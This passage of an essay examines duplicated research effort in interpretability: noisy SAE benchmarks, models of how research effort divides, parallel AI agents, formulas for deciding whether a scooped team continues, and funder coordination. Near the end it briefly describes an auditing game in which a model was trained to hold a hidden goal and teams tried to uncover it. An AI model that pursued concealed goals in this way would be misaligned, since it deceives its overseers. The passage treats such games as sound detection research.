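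The tests worked better on SAEs that were plainly different. When Chanin compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs at two levels of sparsity, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar variants. Clearly different attempts therefore offer more real variation to choose from than similar ones, and the available tests are more likely to detect it.

The audit also affects how much to trust the earlier result for Matryoshka SAEs. They led on five measures, including the two that Chanin now advises against. The other three were absorption, which the audit didn't cover, and versions of the classification and fact-changing tests, which held up better.

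Artificial data offers a separate check. In *SynthSAEBench* (February 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from 16,384 known features. Some features tended to occur together, and others formed hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". They trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, using five seeds at every L0, and compared the latents with the true features. The results varied so little between seeds that the spread was mostly invisible on their graphs.

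Matryoshka SAEs found the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones missed, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which different teams had developed, were nearly equal. The best design had an F1 score of about 0.88 out of 1, a measure of how accurately a latent detects its feature. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers reached 0.97.

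Training one of these SAEs takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 chip, so one chip could try about 70 ideas a day with very little noise. The weakness is that the results may depend on the structure the designers gave the data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied that structure, the ranking mostly stayed the same, but the original L1 design matched the true features best in one setting, where the strength of each feature varied a lot. They recommend using artificial data to develop and diagnose designs, then testing the promising ones on real language models. Chanin also co-wrote *SAEBench*, so these studies are less independent than studies by three separate teams would have been.

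### Spreading teams across different ideas

In 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher examined what leads researchers to try different approaches, in work on what he called the division of cognitive labour. He argued that the best plan for a field may require some researchers to work on an approach that everyone agrees is less promising.

Imagine ten teams choosing between approach A, which has a 60% chance of working, and approach B, which has a 30% chance. To keep things simple, one team is enough to give an approach its full chance. If each team picks the approach more likely to work, all ten choose A, and the field has a 60% chance of success. If at least one team tries B, the chance that something works rises to

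1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%.

Kitcher's less obvious point was that a desire for credit can produce this better division. Suppose a successful approach earns one unit of credit, shared equally among its teams. If all ten teams work on A, each can expect 0.06 units, while the first to switch to B can expect 0.3. Teams keep switching until seven are on A and three on B, when another switch would lower the switching team's expected credit.

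This depends on everyone knowing who is working on what. When teams keep their projects private, they can't tell which approaches are crowded and move away from them. It also depends on the field crediting unusual approaches that work. Matryoshka SAEs looked mediocre on reconstruction, the measure that most SAE papers reported, and if reviewers had cared only about that, there would have been little reward for building one.

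Sharing results can also narrow a field's choices too soon. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates researchers choosing between a method whose success rate they all know and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each researcher uses whichever method currently looks better and learns from the results of the colleagues they are connected to. If the first tests of the new method go badly by chance and everybody sees them, everybody may drop it, and nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. In the simulations, communities with fewer connections settled on the better method more reliably but more slowly.

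The model does not show that interpretability teams should keep their results to themselves. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) reran it with other settings and found that the benefit of fewer connections often disappeared. In a 2016 version of the paper, they call reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". According to *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), they found that the benefit appears only for hard problems. In these problems, the two methods are almost equally good, the community is small and each experiment is too small to tell the methods apart.

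That range is narrow. Suppose the known method works 50% of the time and the new one works 50.1% of the time. In nearly half of tests with 1,000 cases, the new method would score below 50% and look discouraging. If the new method works 55% of the time, this would happen in fewer than one test in a thousand.

Comparing two similar SAE variants is hard in this sense, but a field that picks the slightly worse variant doesn't lose much. Zollman's worry is more serious when the first tests of a very different idea are misleading. The neglect of single neurons may be an example. If Nick Cammarata is right, a few striking cases of confusing neurons persuaded most of the field to study other things, and far fewer people then collected the evidence that might have changed that view. Some researchers kept publishing on neurons throughout, so the idea survived without secrecy. Zollman found in later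 work that researchers with strong initial opinions can keep an idea alive even when everyone shares results.

It is less clear how often parallel teams come up with the same idea. In 2011 Laura Kornish and Karl Ulrich measured this in five collections containing 1,368 ideas for new products and businesses, which people had proposed without seeing what others had suggested. Repetition was quite low. From the repeats they found, Kornish and Ulrich estimated that an unlimited number of similar people would eventually produce about 1,000 different ideas for the narrowest topic and more than 2,000 for the broader ones. The more unusual ideas were not generally more valuable, so being different is useful mainly because it adds another chance of success.

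Teams are much more likely to pick the same idea when there are few plausible ones. If four teams each pick at random from 1,000 equally likely ideas, the chance that any two coincide is about 0.6%. With only 10 ideas, it is about 50%. "Make a useful interpretability tool" may be like the first case, but "fix shrinkage in SAEs" is much closer to the second. Some ideas are also more obvious than others, which makes coincidences even more likely.

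### Parallel research by AI agents

AI agents make parallel attempts much easier to start. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of work by its human researchers. OpenAI published more detailed measurements in *Research acceleration* on 18 November 2026.

The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of task, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI estimated these rates of success without human help:

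| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Research tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | | 25% (August to October) |

In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March can't be attributed to improvement alone.

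The benefit of running several agents on a task in the first row depends on whether they tend to fail on the same tasks. If their failures were independent, at least one of two agents would succeed with probability 1 − 0.54² = 71%, and at least one of four with probability 91%. But the 46% success rate could also mean that the agents always solve the same 46% of tasks and never solve the rest. Four agents would then still succeed only 46% of the time, at four times the cost. Copies of one model have the same training, so their failures are probably partly correlated, which would put the success rate for four agents between 46% and 91%.

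Open-ended research has the same problem, because copies of a model tend to suggest the same things. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. Only about 200 per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates, far more repetition than Kornish and Ulrich found among people. That model is now old, and its instructions may have made the repetition worse. Using models from several companies may help less than hoped. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that different language models often give very similar answers to the same open-ended question.

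These studies measured ideas and answers rather than completed research, so they don't show how often agents that run experiments and react to the results end up with the same method. Unexpected results could lead the agents to different methods, or a shared benchmark could lead them all to the same small adjustment.

An organisation that runs many agents has some advantages over a field of separate teams. It can give each agent a different starting idea, keep a shared record of what the agents have tried, and stop the weaker projects after a first round, much as Nelson's air force stops work on a losing prototype. Agents also don't need credit to advance a career, so one can spend a week on the 30% approach.

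Running more parallel attempts can't make a noisy test reliable. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.75 and τ = 1, the expected gain from choosing among four SAE variants was 0.23. With 1,000 variants it would be about 0.72, roughly three times the gain for 250 times as many attempts. The winner's measured lead would average about 3.6, but four-fifths of it would still be due to luck.

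## Choosing whether to continue, merge, compare or stop

A team that finds someone else building the same method can continue as planned, merge with the other team, turn its project into a comparison of the two methods, or stop. It can decide by asking six questions in this order:

1. Is the other method really the same?
2. Does the team's own method rest on a different assumption?
3. Could any available test show which method is better?
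4. How many attempts already exist?
5. How much work remains?
6. Would a comparison be worth more than another variant?

### Working through the questions

Before reading the other paper closely, the team should save a dated copy of its own code and results. Its work is most useful as confirmation if the team can show that it reached its answer without knowing the other team's.

The team can then compare the formulas and training objectives. If these differ in ways that change the main result, the team can usually continue, cite the other work and explain the difference.

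If the methods are nearly the same, a different assumption can still justify a second project. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on the moves of the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from its activations with non-linear probes, which are small neural networks. Neel Nanda later did the same on the same model with linear probes, which only compute weighted sums. His question was nearly the same, but his result supported the idea that the model represents the board as simple directions. Nanda uses this case in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) as an example of novelty that needs careful wording, because he had to avoid taking credit for Li's discovery.

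The third question is whether a test could detect the improvement the team hopes for. On targeted probe perturbation, one of the noisier SAEBench tests, the average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083. A 10% improvement would be a difference of about 0.0094. Averaging n runs of the test reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the team would need about (0.083/0.0094)² ≈ 78 runs for each SAE. This would reduce only the noise from the test itself.

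The clearest sign that a team should stop is that it can't name a feasible experiment that might persuade anyone to use its method instead of the existing one. The experiment could test a different assumption, or show that the new method takes fewer resources or is easier to use. Without one, more development won't help, although what the team has already found may still be worth posting.

Attempts are hard to count because some are still private. A team working on shrinkage that saw *ProLU* in April 2024 would have counted one rival, but three more designs appeared by July. When a widely read post has just described a problem, it is safer to assume that several teams that haven't published yet are also working on it.

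For the fifth question, only the remaining work matters, because stopping can't recover the months already spent. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who starts about five times as many papers as he finishes, argues in *How to win a best paper award* (2026) that a researcher should drop a mediocre paper that is 90% complete if a far more important one comes along. He also warns that new ideas always sound more exciting than ones people have worked on for months. That warning seems especially relevant to a team that has just been scooped, because its own project probably looks worse that day than it is.

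### Two worked decisions

The formula for the best of n attempts gives a rough value for one more:

gain = cₙ × σ²(1 − ρ) / √(σ²(1 − ρ) + τ²)

Here σ is the spread in quality between attempts, ρ is how similar the attempts are, τ is the error in the test, and cₙ is the expected lead of the best of n attempts. Both examples set σ to 1.

In the first example, a team has an idea for an SAE variant and finds three similar ones already published. It guesses that ρ is 0.75 and τ is 1, so the part of the formula after cₙ is 0.25/√1.25 = 0.22. A fourth attempt raises cₙ from 0.85 to 1.03, so it adds

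0.18 × 0.22 = 0.04σ.

In the other example, a team finds only one existing method, and its own takes a different route to the same goal. It might be using single neurons where the other team used an SAE. It guesses that ρ is 0.2 and has a better test, with τ at 0.5. The same part of the formula is now 0.8/√1.05 = 0.78. A second attempt raises cₙ from 0 to 0.56, so it adds

0.56 × 0.78 = 0.44σ.

If σ were 5 points on a benchmark, the fourth SAE variant would be expected to add 0.2 points and the different method 2.2.

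All of these inputs are guesses, so it is worth trying others:

| Similarity and test error | Gain from a second attempt | Gain from a fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.75, τ = 1 | 0.13σ | 0.04σ |
| ρ = 0.75, τ = 0.5 | 0.20σ | 0.06σ |
| ρ = 0.2, τ = 1 | 0.34σ | 0.11σ |
| ρ = 0.2, τ = 0.5 | 0.44σ | 0.14σ |

A fourth attempt under the best of these conditions is worth about as much as a second attempt under the worst. Changing the similarity also matters more here than halving the test error.

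A team can measure τ by training one method with several seeds and looking at the spread of the scores. ρ is harder to estimate, but the team can ask how likely its own method would be to fail if the other one turned out to be useless. If failure would be almost certain, ρ is close to 1.

How much work remains can change the decision. Suppose the fourth SAE variant needs one more week and the different method needs ten. Both then add 0.04σ per week of work. Finishing a nearly complete variant can therefore be reasonable even on a crowded topic, unless the week could be better used.

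Comparing the existing variants may be better than adding a fourth. With three variants and one training run of each, choosing the top scorer gives an expected gain of 0.19σ. Training each variant four times halves τ and raises the gain to 0.30σ. That increase of 0.11σ is nearly three times what a fourth variant would add, and it requires no new method, though it does take nine more training runs. If the team has already built its own variant, including it in the comparison brings the total increase to 0.17σ.

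The formula leaves out some things that could change the answer. It assumes that every attempt has the same expected quality, but a later team can do better by learning from earlier ones. It puts no value on confirming a result. It also assumes that people will adopt the winner, but they may not if their code is already built around another method.

### What each choice needs

| Choice | What it needs | How it can fail |
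|---|---|---|
| Continue | A difference the team can state in one sentence, and a test that can detect it | The team tunes its own method more carefully than the existing one and reports an improvement that isn't real |
| Merge | Experiments or skills that complement each other, and early agreement on credit | The discussions take longer than finishing separately would have |
| Compare | Code for both methods, the same model and data, several seeds and equal tuning | The test is too noisy or measures the wrong thing |
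| Stop | Somewhere to post the existing results | The results disappear and another team repeats the work |

A merger makes most sense when each team has something the other lacks. For example, the two Matryoshka SAE teams combined their work on a small model and a larger one. Ideally, both teams finish their overlapping experiments before they talk in detail. Otherwise the second result will be less independent, and the joint paper will offer weaker evidence than two separate ones.

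Approaching another team is easier if you have something to offer. After a talk by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, Carlini asked him whether the work could be extended in a certain direction, and Shamir didn't know how. Carlini spent the next 12 hours working out a partial solution and emailed it to him. The two of them and three others eventually wrote a paper that won a best paper award. Carlini advises people who send such an email to say what they have already solved and where they need help.

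A comparison can also show that both methods work for a different reason than their inventors thought. Nanda gives the example of RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors attributed its success to a meaningful steering vector, but later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well, because any large enough vector disrupted the model. They would not have discovered this by developing another variant of RMU with a slightly better vector.

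The person running a comparison usually has a favourite, which is a problem when it is their own method. A simple safeguard is to agree with the other team on the tests and the amount of tuning before training anything, and to let that team choose the settings for its method.

### Posting only the differences

Researchers who stop a duplicate project can still share what they found. After a researcher posted an analysis of Othello-GPT using SAEs, a commenter pointed out that a group in Nanda's training programme had tried the same thing. The group's code was public, but its results weren't. A member of the group replied that they had trained SAEs of several sizes, with several sparsity penalties, and had found "extremely similar results". After seeing the post, they no longer thought they needed to write these up.

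The post welcomed the confirmation but suggested an option between publishing a full paper and publishing nothing. The group could publish a "diff", a short post listing only where the methods and results differed or agreed. Readers had liked an earlier post of this kind comparing the two SAE methods from autumn 2023.

This was good advice because the group's SAEs covered a range of sizes and penalties, so a table of the results could have shown whether the finding depended on those settings. A comment that the results were similar doesn't show this, and people who read only the original post may never see it. It is unclear whether the group ever wrote the comparison.

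A diff post can be very short:

- the model, the layer and the data
- the settings that differ from the published work
- the results that match, with numbers
- the results that don't match
- the date of the experiments, and whether the team had seen the other work by then
- a link to the code

A team could write up its results in an afternoon. The write-up is even more useful if the team failed to get the published result, since unpublished failures leave readers too confident in a finding. But a scooped team may not want to spend even an afternoon on the project, and it will get little credit for doing so.

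### What experienced researchers advise

Carlini describes simultaneous discovery as an ordinary part of research, and has been on both sides of it many times. He thinks whoever publishes first gets a disproportionate share of the credit. His main advice is to work on things that other people wouldn't do, or at least not for several months, because he thinks the size of a contribution depends on how much later someone else would have made it.

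Others worry less about being scooped. The Times Higher Education article *It’s not the end of the world if your research gets ‘scooped’* says its author had never seen a paper rejected because a similar one had come out a few months earlier, and thought most editors and reviewers wouldn't know about the other paper. An essay on a London School of Economics blog argues that being scooped hardly ever matters and is a sign that the researcher is asking good questions.

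Evidence from structural biology lies between these views. Scooped projects were almost as likely to be published as the projects that beat them, but their papers received 21% fewer citations.

Carlini's rule about months is useful for choosing a project but too harsh on one that is nearly finished. It gives a duplicate almost no value, although an independent second result can make a finding considerably more believable. One of his own papers did well even though it wasn't the first on its topic, membership inference, which means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Other people had already published such attacks. Carlini's team proposed a simpler approach and a different way of measuring success, and took unusual care over the explanation. He says that the exact method no longer really matters, but people still cite the paper because it is readable and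 the field adopted its way of measuring success. This is one example from a very successful researcher, so it can't show how often such papers do well.

In guidance updated in September 2025, Nanda warned newcomers to interpretability about fads, lines of research that are popular for a year or so and then reach their limits. He thought the field was near the end of a fad for incremental SAE research, by which he meant small changes to the design, first demonstrations that SAEs can be applied to something, and papers that pick a task and see how SAEs do on it. He included some of his own papers in this criticism.

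He made exceptions for methods that were meaningfully different or that addressed a conceptual fault, and gave Matryoshka SAEs as an example. He still recommended SAEs for exploring a model when researchers don't know what they are looking for. His advice fits the formula fairly well, since he discouraged attempts with a high ρ and encouraged those with a low one.

Nanda expected people to disagree about SAEs, and told readers who believed in a direction he had criticised that he might be wrong. Researchers have continued to work on SAEs, sometimes with good reason. Jørgensen and Hansen's 2026 paper substantially corrected the comparison in *AxBench*, though it might have looked like one more attempt to apply SAEs to steering. A rule against crowded topics would have discouraged that work, even though researchers looking for better comparisons had a reason to do it.

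In his advice on writing papers, Nanda says he would count a rigorous, large-scale replication of a shaky result as novel because it changes what people should believe, and likewise a careful failure to replicate a popular paper. He accepts that reviewers often disagree, so he recommends stating very clearly what is new and what isn't. He is less interested in papers that apply a method in a standard setting where he already expected it to work. He would learn little from success there, and failure could just mean that the researchers made a mistake.

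Nanda also suggests working in sprints of one or two weeks and switching projects after each sprint unless the current project is going very well. If a team has found an overlap, the end of its current sprint is a natural time to go through the six questions.

### What funders and programme leads can do

Someone who funds or supervises many teams can often spot an overlap before the work begins, because they read the proposals. They can also publish lists of open problems, pay for shared tests, arrange joint releases and deliberately fund rival approaches. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these steps has reduced duplication in interpretability, so the evidence comes from individual examples.

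The best-documented public list began as Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Another researcher turned it into a spreadsheet where people could record what they were working on. The announcement, *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, says the spreadsheet was meant mainly to help people find problems, and secondarily to help them avoid duplicating work and find collaborators.

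Few people seem to have used the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* to coordinate. In a copy with entries up to May 2025, only 28 of the first 98 problems have any entry. Eight of those 28 have only the name of someone who planned to work on the problem, in some cases nearly two years earlier. One problem has a link to an October 2023 explanation of how a model does addition, but someone else signed up for it in April 2025. That may not have been a duplicate, since the problem also covered subtraction.

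Someone made a better-looking copy of the list on another website, and people signed up on both. In November 2023, one person signed up on the original for a problem about training one model on several algorithmic tasks. In January 2024, another person signed up for the same problem on the copy. Neither version shows both names, so anyone who checked only one would have missed the other person.

The list also went out of date. In July 2024 Nanda added a warning that he no longer recommended it as a source of problems, partly because it didn't mention SAEs. It therefore couldn't have helped with the most crowded topic in the field. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published 45 project ideas that year, partly because Nanda's list was over 18 months old. Apollo said the older list had been very useful to people entering the field, and helping them was the list's main purpose.

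A list would probably work better if there were only one version, sign-ups expired after a few months and somebody had paid time to maintain it. Even then it might not prevent much duplication. Suppose that ten teams together lose 400 hours a year to duplicate work, and that a list prevents 5% to 15% of it, the same reduction that earlier disclosure achieved for infringing US patent applications. That would save 20 to 60 hours. If each team spent ten minutes a month on the list, upkeep would take 20 hours a year, leaving a net saving of 0 to 40 hours. If each pair of teams instead held an hour-long call every month, with one person from each team, the calls would take 1,080 hours a year, more than twice the time lost to duplication.

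Teams may also worry that a list gives away their ideas. Carlini thinks this fear is mostly misplaced, because other researchers already have more ideas than time and whoever had the idea has a head start. This is less reassuring in interpretability, where another team can train an SAE in a day and AI agents can do much of the coding. A team could reduce the risk by listing its problem but not its solution, which would still let others see that the topic was becoming crowded.

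Shared benchmarks make it easier to find out which version of a method is better, though they don't stop people from building the same thing. SAEBench, for example, let researchers use the same code to compare seven designs. But a benchmark can also push everybody towards the same target. A funder could reduce this risk by paying for several tests that measure different things, and for regular checks on whether the tests work.

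Auditing games are another way to compare approaches. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then had several teams compete to find it. The organisers knew the answer, so they could judge success directly. Teams using interpretability tools came first and third, and a team that relied on black-box techniques, which don't use a model's internals, came second. Nanda thinks the result was somewhat ambiguous but that the format has a lot of potential. With so few teams, the result could easily depend on who was in each one, so repeating the game with more teams would show more clearly which tools help.

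Joint releases help once teams know about each other. If two teams agree to publish on the same day and cite each other, neither is scooped or has to rush. But the faster team has to wait, and so do the people who could be using its results. Teams can also release a shared overview of ongoing work. Researchers from several organisations did this in 2025 for attribution graphs, which trace the internal steps behind a model's answer. Nanda, who helped write an accompanying list of open problems, says he and his co-authors tried to choose problems without starting another fad.

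Any central guidance can lead to duplicate research, because people who read the same list of problems may all choose the one at the top. A well-known supervisor's advice or a funder's taste can have the same effect. To reduce this risk, a funder could publish longer lists in random order, or show different applicants different parts of the list.

Funding rival approaches deals with this problem more directly. Suppose three teams are already working on similar SAE variants, with ρ = 0.75 and τ = 1, and a funder has money for one more team. A fourth similar variant would add 0.04σ. The formula doesn't cover a less similar fourth method, but an approximate calculation suggests that one with a correlation of 0.2 with each of the other three would add about 0.24σ. It would add about 0.10σ even if the funder expected it to be half a standard deviation worse than the others on average.

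This is a good reason to fund some approaches that look less promising, as Kitcher argued. It doesn't justify funding a method just because it is unusual, since the benefit disappears if the method is bad enough or if nobody can test it fairly against the others. The funder also risks choosing "rivals" that share an assumption. For example, a new SAE design, a new training loss and a new sparsity penalty all rely on the assumption that a model represents concepts as directions, though they may look like three different approaches.

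Interpretability also competes with other safety research for people and money. The field has grown from a handful of researchers to potentially hundreds in about five years, according to the introduction to Nanda's 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarises Nanda as believing that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, although it still needs people. If that is right, the best alternative to another SAE variant may sometimes be a project outside interpretability.

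Funders could collect much better evidence at little cost by asking every team, at the end of its grant, whether it had found overlapping work, when it found out, how much of its own work remained at that point and what it decided to do. A few years of answers would show how common overlaps are, including those that never reach publication, and whether teams that used a shared list found them sooner.
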